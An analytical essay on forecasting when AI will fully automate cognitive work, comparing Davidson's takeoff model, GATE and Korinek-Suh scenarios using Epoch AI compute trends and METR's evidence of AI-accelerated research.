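The model interpolates linearly between these points on a logarithmic scale. For example, 75 percent is halfway between 50 and 100, so it is 1.14 OOMs short of full automation. The 0 percent row marks the point at which AI begins to automate any work in the model.

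Progress speeds up along this curve. At first, each OOM of effective compute adds about 9 percentage points. Between 20 and 50 percent it adds 17 or 18, and above 50 percent it adds about 22. The model therefore has no long tail of tasks that need far more compute than the rest. These proportions are assumptions. Oddly, they mean that widening the gap while keeping the 20 percent point fixed also lowers the compute needed for the first few percent.

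We can also use this curve to estimate the gap from past progress. Suppose GPT-4 could do less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks and the leading models of late 2025 could do 20 percent. By the formula, GPT-4 was behind those models by about half the gap between 20 and 100 percent. If efficiency tripled every year, the late-2025 models had 2.3 to 2.7 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4, so the gap would be about 4.5 to 5.7 OOMs. With Davidson's slower rate of algorithmic progress, it would be 2.6 to 3.7 OOMs.

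Those results are close to his estimate, but they depend on the assumption that the 2025 models could do 20 percent of cognitive work. If the share was lower, the gap would be much wider. The results also depend on later tasks following earlier ones in the proportions given by the formula.

### Can the first 20 percent reveal how hard the rest is?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) consider several possible patterns of difficulty. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they would measure by the compute a machine needs to perform each one. As technology improves, machines can do all tasks below a rising threshold, so the share they can do depends on how many tasks lie at each level of complexity. The same question of how tasks are distributed arises on Davidson's scale, which measures training compute instead.

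In the unbounded case, task complexity has no upper limit. Korinek and Suh model it with a Pareto distribution, so every tenfold rise in the threshold removes the same fraction of the remaining tasks. In their "business-as-usual" simulation, the remaining share shrinks by about 1 percent a year, so it takes about 70 years to halve and never reaches zero.

Their bounded case assumes that task complexity has a maximum, on the grounds that the human brain can only do a finite amount of computation. The share of tasks that machines can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the threshold until it reaches 100 percent. They simulate versions in which this takes 20 years and 5 years, the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. A limit on what the brain computes shows that human work has a most complex task in this sense, but not how far away that task is or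 how much training AI would need to learn it.

They also mix the two, so that machines take over one group of tasks quickly while the others have an endless tail. They include the tail because law or custom may reserve some work for humans. Davidson counts such work as automatable, so on his scale only technically difficult tasks would create a tail.

Korinek and Suh chose scenarios that differ from the start, but their formulas can also be set to produce the same past progress. The table assumes that AI went from 0 to 20 percent of cognitive tasks over 2 OOMs of effective compute, as in the 4-OOM case of the Full Takeoff Model, and continues that progress in four ways. In the mixed version, 40 percent of tasks follow the bounded pattern and are all automated after 5 OOMs, while the compute required for the other 60 percent has no upper limit.

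| Pattern of difficulty | Share after 1 OOM | After 2 OOMs | After 6 OOMs | After 10 OOMs | From 20 percent to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | 9% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 4 OOMs |
| Bounded | 10% | 20% | 60% | 100% | 8 OOMs |
| Mixed | 10% | 20% | 51% | 58% | never |
| Unbounded | 11% | 20% | 49% | 67% | never |

Over the first 2 OOMs, the four are never more than about 2 percentage points apart. No one can measure the share of automatable tasks precisely enough to distinguish them. So even a perfect record of how much compute it took to reach 20 percent would be consistent with full automation being 4 OOMs away, 8 OOMs away, or unreachable.

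More progress would make only some of the patterns easier to tell apart. When the Full Takeoff Model reaches 50 percent, the other three patterns are between 34 and 37 percent, a difference that people might notice. But those three would still be too close to tell apart, even though they differ in whether they have a definite end. The mixed pattern is especially misleading because it keeps pace with the bounded one until the easier tasks run out, at about half of all cognitive work, and then nearly stops.

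To learn more about how much compute the last tasks will need, forecasters have to look at the hardest ones. If AI fails at a month-long project but completes most of its parts, and each new model gets further, the remaining compute gap is probably modest. If larger models do no better at the project, or nobody has the data to train them on it, the last tasks could be many orders of magnitude of compute away, even while the overall percentage of tasks automated is rising quickly.

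## How fast is that distance being covered, and what dates follow?

The date of full automation depends on when AI reaches the 20 percent point, how wide the gap is and how fast effective compute grows:

date of full automation = date of the 20 percent point + (gap in OOMs ÷ OOMs gained per year)

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it gains 1.08 OOMs a year (the base-10 logarithm of 12) and crosses a four-OOM gap in 3.7 years. The table covers other gaps and growth rates. Its last column assumes a 20 percent point in mid-2025 and uses Davidson's best guess of a four-OOM gap.

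| Growth a year | OOMs a year | Years for 1 OOM | 2 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 8 OOMs | Full automation, 4 OOMs from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.40 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 20.1 | 2035 |
| 3.2x | 0.50 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 2033 |
| 5x | 0.70 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 2031 |
| 12x | 1.08 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 2029 |

The interactive version of the Full Takeoff Model started with growth of roughly 2.5x a year in 2023. Davidson's simplest estimate averages 3.2x a year, or half an order of magnitude. The 5x row uses Epoch AI's figure for growth in physical training compute and excludes better algorithms. The 12x row includes them by multiplying 4x, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of 4x to 5x annual growth in training compute, by its estimate of about 3x for algorithmic progress. Using 5x for compute gives 15x, which shortens the time from 3.7 years to 3.4.

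The formula dates the training run, and an early date leaves less time to make enough chips to replace the people doing the work.

### Growth in training compute

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, mostly because of higher spending. Training costs rose 3.5x a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives compute growth of 5.2x a year.

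Davidson expected chip performance per dollar to double about every three years at first, but it has doubled every 1.7 years. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a rate measured over those few years may not last.

The fivefold trend is also less certain for recent models. There is little public data on the leading developers' training runs after early 2025, and the largest known run has hardly grown since Grok-3. Each company's chip supply is a useful check. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold growth a year. OpenAI also needs chips for customers and experiments, so its training runs can grow faster than its chip supply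 only if they use a larger share of the chips or last longer.

### How fast algorithms improve

The 3x figure for algorithms comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months is 2.8x a year. The study covered only pre-training.

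Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. Its main method gives about 6x a year, according to Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's own best guess, which includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training, is 10x, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates 3x from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That supports the older figure only indirectly, because it measures the cost of using models rather than training them.

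The highest estimate is about 60x a year, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks how the least compute needed to reach each level of capability fell over time. This is the wrong speed for crossing the gap, because matching existing models is easier than surpassing them. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. But distillation needs a more capable model to copy, so it does little to create abilities that no model has yet.

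The next table combines each estimate with fivefold growth in physical compute.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Efficiency gain a year | Growth in effective compute | Years for 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's assumption | 1.3x | 6.6x | 4.9 |
| Epoch AI's original estimate | 3x | 15x | 3.4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6x | 30x | 2.7 |
| Ho's best guess | 10x (2x to 50x) | 50x (10x to 250x) | 2.4 (1.7 to 4.0) |
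| MIRI, catching up only | 60x | 300x | 1.6 |

Ho calls the evidence shoddy. One method measures how fast the compute needed by models of similar capability fell over time, but often only a handful of models are available. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a fivefold gain a month, or 244 million-fold a year. Other methods wrongly assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that correcting for this could make the rate as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's earlier estimates.

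Ho also points out that at 10x a year, algorithms would have become a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The designs of the two models don't differ enough to explain that. Better data probably accounts for much of the gain, since developers now filter their data heavily and write or generate examples of the tasks they want models to do. If so, efficiency has risen fastest on the tasks developers chose to work on, and more slowly on average across all cognitive work.

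### Algorithms that need more compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where past gains came from. They took a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and removed modern improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced it less than tenfold.

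They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16, so each tenfold increase in compute made its advantage about 2.6 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, and the benefits of both depend on the amount of compute.

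This weakens the formula's assumption that compute and algorithms grow independently. If much of the gain in efficiency comes from using the same algorithms at a larger scale, slower growth in compute also slows the gain from algorithms. A developer with a fixed supply of chips could not count on efficiency growing 3x a year.

Davidson's scale is based on 2020 algorithms, which already included Transformers, introduced in 2017. Leaving out the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces their total to about tenfold. Over the six years from 2017 to 2023, that is roughly 1.5x a year, not far above Davidson's cautious assumption.

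But the experiments left out reinforcement learning and most of the gains from better data. They also used at most about 1e18 FLOP, and the extrapolation goes five orders of magnitude further. Models improved during 2025 without much known growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale does. A rate of about 3x still seems reasonable for the next few years if compute keeps growing, but it would be much harder to defend if compute stopped growing.

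The algorithmic rate matters less if the gap is estimated from past progress. If the models of late 2025 had reached 20 percent, then in the roughly 2.7 years after GPT-4, AI covered about half as many OOMs as remain before full automation. Faster algorithmic progress would increase both the OOMs covered and the OOMs remaining in proportion. At an unchanged speed, the rest would therefore take about twice as long, until around 2031, whichever rate is right. Combining a gap based on slow algorithmic progress with a speed based on fast progress would be a mistake.

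### How long spending, power and chips can keep up

Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than the AI industry as a whole by using a growing share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that they had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20 percent share becomes about 80 percent within five years. Their share will stop rising sooner if Google, Meta and xAI also want more. Once it stops, the leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

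The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing about 2.5x a year, down from roughly 6x in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The top developers' spending on compute is growing faster, at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the top developers can no longer take a larger share of the total, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. If investment were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $4 trillion in 2029. Josh You concludes that this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth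 dramatically.

AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive work might provide that growth, since Davidson valued those tasks at about $10 trillion a year. But developers can spend only what customers pay or investors will lend. Slow adoption would therefore delay full automation, even though Davidson's definition of it doesn't depend on adoption. For now, an August 2026 Epoch AI analysis of Anthropic suggests that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth.

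Construction times may also limit how fast compute grows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will prefer to scale up in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the results before paying for the next. Larger projects take longer, so the steps get further apart. A gigawatt data centre, with enough power for roughly a million American homes, takes about 2.1 years to build. If developers waited that long between tenfold steps, compute would grow only 3x a year.

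In practice they don't wait, and several very large sites are already on the way. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Under the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of 1e27 FLOP for 2026 models, all of Hyperion could do about 2e28 FLOP in three months. So if a company devoted an entire site to one training run, planned construction would allow roughly another 20-fold increase by 2028, enough to keep up the fivefold trend.

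Training runs have also grown about 1.4x longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months are not worth the wait when better chips and algorithms keep arriving. Without longer runs, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6x unless developers added chips faster.

Data may become scarce at about the same time. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that a 4e27 FLOP model could need 400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, while Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, holds about 240 trillion before filtering. Developers can train on the same text about five times with little loss. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects machine-generated text, images and video to make up the shortage, and projects that models in 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of 2025's largest. Together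 with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, that would be more than five OOMs.

The table below shows how much a slowdown after mid-2028 would matter, assuming 12x growth until then. In the second row, spending on the largest run stops growing at that point, while chips improve 1.49x a year and algorithms still improve 3x a year. In the third row, algorithmic progress also falls to 1.5x a year, as it might if it depends on scale.

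| After mid-2028 | Growth a year | Date with a 4-OOM gap | Date with an 8-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12x | early 2029 | late 2032 |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5x | late 2029 | late 2035 |
| Algorithms slow down too | 2.2x | late 2030 | early 2042 |

If the gap is four OOMs, more than three are covered by mid-2028, so even the severe slowdown delays full automation by less than two years. The delay grows to nine years if the gap is eight OOMs. The limits would also matter more if AI reached the 20 percent point later, because less of the distance would be covered during the years of fast growth.

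### What happens when AI does part of the research

Davidson estimated the time from 20 percent to full automation in several steps, and only the later steps include AI's help with research.

| Davidson's estimate | Gap (OOMs) | Years from 20 percent to 100 percent | Average OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple division, no help from AI | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Detailed simulation of human investment | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
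| The same simulation with automation | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Median of the Monte Carlo analysis | 3.3 | 3 | 1.1 |

For the 8-year estimate, Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential when it can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks. World spending on AI chips then doubles every three years, and developers use a quickly rising share of those chips for the largest training run. Together with better chips and algorithms, this increases effective compute by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, and by about 0.4 once the share reaches its limit. The rising share supplies one of the four OOMs, and the other three take 7.5 years at 0.4 a year, which rounds to 8.

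The estimate of 12 years comes from modelling human investment in more detail. New chip designs don't reach customers at once, because manufacturers may have to upgrade factories or build new ones. Doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles the rate of progress. Both effects slow growth. At this stage, the simulation leaves out any help from AI.

Adding that help cuts the 12 years to 5. Automation raises research output the same way it raises world output in Davidson's toy model of growth. If AI does a share x of the tasks, output is multiplied by between 1/(1−x) and the cube of that number, so automating half of the research multiplies its output by two to eight. The gain is limited because the remaining human tasks slow down the rest.

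A rough calculation shows why this more than halves the time. The gap can be split into four parts that would each take three years without AI. If AI does 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the research in successive parts, and research output rises only by the minimum, they take 2.4, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 years, for a total of 6. Davidson's simulation gives 5 years, partly because AI also raises world output, which pays for larger training runs. The simulation also includes effects that slow research, such as the need for computing power to run experiments and the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

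The median of 3 years comes from simulations that vary the inputs. Redrawing implausible combinations lowers the typical gap to 3.3 OOMs, which cuts the time to about 4 years. In some simulations, AI research is also much easier to automate than other work, so AI already does much of it by the 20 percent point, which lowers the median to about 3 years. A tenth of the simulations take less than 0.8 years, and another tenth take more than 12.5. If full automation requires only about 1e31 FLOP, the median is 1.7 years.

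Most of the acceleration comes near the end. Ten years before full automation, algorithmic efficiency in the median simulation doubles every 2.9 years. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years with five years left, 1.2 years with two years left, and 0.2 years in the last year. A constant-growth table cannot reflect this acceleration because it applies one growth rate to the whole gap. A forecaster halfway through the period could measure current growth accurately and still predict a date for full automation that is years too late.

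The feedback could also be weaker than Davidson assumed. He put the returns to software research at 1.25, and any value above 1 means AI could in principle keep speeding up its own improvement without more chips. Ho notes that faster past progress implies higher returns, but that estimates of the returns may count gains from larger training runs as gains from research. Ho expects the shortage of compute to prevent the most extreme acceleration, and gives perhaps a 15 percent chance of about five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a year.

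Another mistake is to assume that doubling the speed of research permanently doubles the growth rate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that its authors' previous forecasting model did this. They corrected the mistake and lowered their estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, which together made their date for fully automated coding about two years later. According to the same work, the Full Takeoff Model with updated growth rates gives full automation in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE gives 2034.

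### Growth that already includes AI's help

Epoch AI's original estimate of algorithmic progress used models from before 2024, which were built when AI did little AI research. More recent measurements may already include the effect of AI's help. A forecaster who takes a growth rate from 2026 and then applies Davidson's speed-up from automation could count the same effect twice.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to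 AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models.

The earlier period in that comparison ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Progress had already sped up during those months with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, since the first reasoning models of September 2024, while models without reasoning gained 6. Developers were scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that they cannot keep doing so at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute. Some of the recent growth may therefore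 be temporary, regardless of how much AI's help contributed.

Suppose AI improves in proportion to the orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, and that effective compute grew 12x a year in the earlier period. Doubling that pace gives 2.2 OOMs a year, so crossing a four-OOM gap would take 1.9 years. Also applying Davidson's speed-up of about 2.5x would cut this to nine months, but it would count part of the speed-up twice, because the doubling is already mostly due to AI's help.

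To model the feedback separately, a forecaster would first have to remove AI's contribution. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, the pace without it would be 1.2 times the old pace, or 1.3 OOMs a year, and the simulation should start from that rate. The factor of 2.5 may not apply either, since Davidson calculated it for much slower growth in human investment.

A simpler estimate uses the doubled pace directly. If AI reached the 20 percent point in mid-2025 and full automation is four OOMs further, 12x growth until October 2025 and the doubled pace afterwards would bring full automation around mid-2027. With the 1.4x estimate instead of the doubling, it would come in early 2028. Both dates assume that Anthropic's progress on tasks with clear answers extends to all cognitive work, which METR's evidence cannot establish.

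The acceleration might also keep compounding. If it does, Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

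There are reasons to expect less. In October 2026, Epoch AI judged that AI could not yet automate AI research. Large gains on individual tasks can also lead to smaller gains in overall progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, but Thomas Kwa of METR calculated from this only that individual researchers had become more than twice as productive. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that even if AI could do all of the research, millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results, which could limit how much faster they make progress.

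## Does an early 20 percent point bring full automation closer, or only widen the gap?

A training run of 1e26 physical FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to between 4e26 and 2.4e28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, far below Davidson's default of 1e32 for the 20 percent point. If that run was enough for 20 percent, he overestimated the compute needed for full automation, underestimated the gap between 20 percent and full automation, or both. The date of full automation depends heavily on which of these is true.

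### Two ways to correct the defaults

If we keep the four-OOM gap, the requirement for full automation must fall to between 4e30 and 2.4e32. All cognitive work, including the hardest tasks, would then be easier to automate than Davidson thought. If we keep the 1e36 requirement instead, the gap must widen to between 7.6 and 9.4 OOMs. Only the first fifth of the work would then be easier than he thought, and the hardest tasks would be as far off as before.

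The table shows both readings, assuming a 20 percent point in mid-2025 and constant growth. "Fast" means algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and "slow" means it doubles every 2.5 years.

| Algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Full automation with a 4-OOM gap | Gap if full automation takes 1e36 | Full automation at 1e36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 12x a year | 2029 | 7.6 OOMs | 2032 |
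| Slow, with physical compute growing 5x | 6.6x a year | 2030 | 9.4 OOMs | late 2036 |
| Slow, with slow growth in physical compute | 2.5x a year | 2035 | 9.4 OOMs | 2049 |

Each row uses the same rate of algorithmic progress to calculate the size of the gap and the speed at which it closes. Combining the 9.4-OOM gap with 12x growth would give 2034, but that assumes algorithms improved slowly until 2025 and then sped up, which would need separate justification.

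The dates in the last column show when a training run would reach 1e36 if growth stayed constant, so they don't depend on when AI reaches 20 percent. If full automation requires 1e36, reaching 20 percent early brings it closer only through what AI does in the meantime, such as helping with research or attracting investment.

The two readings also require training runs of very different sizes. With 12x growth, of which physical compute contributes 4x, the 2029 date requires a run of about 1.7e28 physical FLOP, slightly less than Meta's planned Hyperion site could do in three months. The 2032 date requires about 1.8e30, a hundred times more. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper behind Epoch AI's model, cites research suggesting that delays in moving data could severely limit training beyond somewhere between 1e28 and 1e31 FLOP. The later date is therefore more exposed to a slowdown in compute.

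### Why a longer takeoff can mean an earlier finish

Davidson calls the period between 20 percent and full automation "takeoff". He argues that if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a slower takeoff brings full automation earlier. In his model, changing the settings to shorten takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three years.

If the requirement for full automation is fixed, a wider gap means a lower requirement for the 20 percent point, so developers reach it sooner. From then on, AI does a growing share of AI research, which speeds up the remaining progress to full automation. The 6 percent point, at which investment starts to grow faster, also comes sooner.

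A simple calculation gives about the same figure. Suppose AI's help makes progress 2.5 times as fast, roughly the speed-up in Davidson's simulation. Two years of takeoff then produce as much progress as five years without help. If a narrower gap makes takeoff two years shorter, developers have to make that progress before AI can do much of the research. This takes them five years instead of two, so full automation comes three years later.

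The same speed-up gives rough dates for an early 20 percent point. In the slowest row of the table, where Davidson's speed-up fits best, 9.4 OOMs take about 24 years without AI's help and nine and a half years with it, so full automation comes around the start of 2035. The four-OOM gap takes four years with AI's help, so full automation comes in 2029. Both dates are earlier than Davidson's defaults, 2040 and 2044, so an early 20 percent point brings full automation forward for either gap if AI helps as much as it does in his simulation.

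Davidson also found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years unless full automation takes at least 1e38 FLOP. He reasoned that progress is already fast and will probably get faster with AI's help, so ten years of it would cover an enormous distance. The 20 percent point was also far above the AI of 2023, so the full requirement had to be high enough to fit both the distance to that point and the distance from there to full automation. If AI reached 20 percent in 2025, the first distance is much smaller. A full requirement of 1e36 then leaves a gap of more than nine orders of magnitude, which could easily take over ten years to cross if AI helped less than Davidson expected.

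### When the inputs depend on each other

Davidson's rule describes what happens in the model when only the gap changes. One critic objected that whatever slows takeoff in reality may also change other inputs. For instance, organisations might struggle to fit AI into their work beyond the first 20 percent of tasks. AI's work on one research task might then do little to make up for a shortage of people on another. Customers might also pay only for models that are cheap to run, so running them longer on each problem would contribute less.

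The critic entered all of these changes together. The critic widened the gap from 1e4 to 1e7, lowered the setting for how well research tasks can substitute for one another from −0.5 to −1.25 (a lower value means they substitute less well), and turned off the option of using more run-time compute to make up for a smaller training run. With the full requirement still at 1e36, takeoff became slower and full automation came later, the opposite of Davidson's rule.

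A shortage of data could have a similar effect. If developers have good training data for the easy tasks but not for the rest, AI might automate the first fifth of cognitive work and then stall. Disappointed investors would spend less, and takeoff would be long even if the remaining tasks in principle needed only modest computation.

These cases don't refute Davidson's rule, but they mean it depends on why the gap is wide. If AI is unusually good at some kinds of work and AI research is one of them, a long takeoff should still bring full automation forward. Davidson expected this, and METR's evidence that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress gives him some support. If the gap is wide because most work is hard to hand over to AI, much of AI research may be hard to hand over too.

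The requirement for full automation may not stay fixed either. Davidson's 100 percent refers to existing tasks, and automation could create new ones that AI can't yet do. He suggested including any such tasks in the requirement and making automated tasks count for less in the model. The critic replied that the requirement would then depend on the date. A longer takeoff leaves more time for new kinds of work to appear, so forecasters would need a good idea of how automation will unfold before they could set the requirement they use to predict it.

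### Harder last tasks, easier first ones

The critic also pointed out an odd result of the model's formula for intermediate percentages. A wider gap stretches every step below the full requirement. If the last tasks get harder and the 20 percent point stays fixed, AI therefore automates the first tasks sooner in the model.

In the critic's example, someone still thinks language models can do 20 percent of tasks but decides that full automation will take much larger reinforcement learning runs. This raises the requirement for full automation from 1e36 to 1e39 and the gap from 1e4 to 1e7, so the 20 percent point stays at 1e32. The last column uses the critic's alternative formula.

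| Share of tasks | Davidson's defaults | 1e39 with Davidson's formula | 1e39 with the critic's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1e36 | 1e39 | 1e39 |
| 50% | 5.2e33 | 1e35 | 5.1e36 |
| 20% | 1e32 | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 | 3.2e30 | 1.4e31 |
| 5% | 3.7e30 | 3.2e29 | 3.7e30 |
| 0% | 1e30 | 3.2e28 | 1e30 |

With Davidson's formula, the compute needed for 6 percent of tasks falls about tenfold, from 5e30 to 5e29. Investment therefore starts to accelerate about two and a half years earlier, even though there is no new evidence about the easy tasks.

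The critic's formula sets the lower points as fixed fractions of the 20 percent requirement: 0.139 for 10 percent of tasks, 0.037 for 5 percent and 0.01 for 0 percent. The 50 percent point is a weighted average of the 20 percent requirement and the full requirement, with a weight of 0.00508 on the full requirement. At Davidson's defaults, this formula reproduces his curve almost exactly. With the higher requirement, takeoff lasts 11 years under the critic's formula and about 8.6 under Davidson's.

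The choice of formula also matters if full automation is easier. Suppose that 20 percent still takes 1e32 FLOP, but a clever trick then takes AI to 100 percent with almost no extra compute. Davidson's formula raises the compute requirements for automation below 20 percent towards 1e32 FLOP, so investors wake up three years later than by default and full automation comes only a little over a year earlier. With the critic's formula, investors wake up at the default time and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier. Takeoff lasts less than a year with either formula.

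According to the critic, Davidson responded that if tasks are bunched together above 20 percent, they should, other things equal, be more bunched together below it too. That makes sense when the gap is changed for a general reason, such as new evidence that some kinds of work are far harder for AI than others, but less sense when the evidence concerns only the last tasks. The critic agreed that the alternative also has a drawback, since the gap no longer affects the lower points at all, and offered it mainly to expose the assumption. In his report, Davidson expects the distance from 1 to 20 percent to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20 to 100, but his formula makes it about half as large.

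If the 20 percent point comes early, Davidson's formula can imply that older AI was more capable than Davidson thought. If full automation takes 1e36 and 20 percent takes 4e26, the formula puts 10 percent at about 4e24. Google's PaLM, from 2022, was equivalent to about 5e24 at the slow rate of algorithmic progress, so it could have done more than 10 percent of cognitive work. In 2023 Davidson thought AI could do less than 1 percent. At the fast rate, the formula puts PaLM at about 4 percent. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, it puts PaLM at about 1 percent or zero.

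If the full requirement stays at 1e36, therefore, either the curve must also change or AI in 2022 was far more useful than it seemed. The critic's formula avoids this problem because it gives PaLM about 1 percent or nothing, however wide the gap is.

### The same choice in GATE

GATE offers a second set of numbers. Its figure for the full requirement, 1e36.5, is slightly higher than Davidson's, but it isn't an independent check. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that both models got their figures with the method of Cotra's biological anchors report.

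GATE sets the gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and the full requirement:

gap in OOMs = gap fraction × (log10 of full requirement − log10 of starting run)

The default starting run is 5e25 FLOP, the estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, which is 10.8 OOMs short of full automation. The default gap fraction of 55 percent makes the gap 5.9 OOMs and puts the threshold near 10^30.6 FLOP. More compute increases the share of tasks that AI can automate only above this threshold, where the share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reaches 100 percent.

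Epoch AI chose 55 percent, within a recommended range of 40 to 80 percent, on what it calls weak evidence. Some studies had predicted that AI could automate a substantial share of work within a decade, by which time growth would bring the largest training runs to about 1e30.5. A fraction of zero would mean that AI automates nothing until it can automate everything. At 100 percent, the threshold falls to the size of the training runs of early 2025, and the gap widens to 10.8 orders of magnitude.

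The threshold only loosely matches the 20 percent point. The formula for the gap fraction labels it 20 percent, but GATE's curve starts at 10 percent by default, and a footnote in *GATE* allows either interpretation. GATE also counts physical tasks, and Epoch AI based the initial 10 percent partly on the automation of work since 1987, most of which had nothing to do with modern AI.

GATE also lets longer thinking at run time make up for less training compute. By default, up to 5 OOMs of extra run-time compute can replace 2.5 OOMs of training compute, so a 5e25 run can do tasks that would otherwise take a run of about 1.6e28. The next table includes this effect and shows what different settings imply for the start of 2025.

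| Full requirement | Gap fraction | Share AI could automate | Distance left to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36.5 | 55% | 10% | 8.3 OOMs |
| 1e36.5 | 86% | 20% | 8.3 OOMs |
| 1e36.5 | 100% | 31% | 8.3 OOMs |
| 1e33 | 74% | 20% | 4.8 OOMs |

Only the gap fraction changes in the first three rows. AI's share in early 2025 triples, but full automation is no closer. The last row uses the lowest full requirement in GATE's range, which gives the same 20 percent but leaves a much shorter distance to full automation. Users who believe AI reached 20 percent early might naturally raise the gap fraction, since it controls how soon automation begins. They would then be assuming, without argument, that the hardest tasks are as difficult as ever.

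Another problem is that GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, but Cotra estimated the requirement for full automation using 2020 algorithms. If Epoch AI didn't adjust for the five years in between, GATE overstates the distance. At GATE's starting rate of algorithmic progress, a doubling every 16 months, the requirement should have fallen from 1e36.5 to 1e35.4 by 2025. If efficiency tripled every year, it should have fallen to 1e34.1.

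GATE also caps further algorithmic progress at a factor of 10,000 by default, so at most 4 of the 10.8 orders of magnitude can come from better algorithms and 2.5 from longer thinking. The other 4.3 have to come from physical compute, which means a training run of about 1e30 FLOP.

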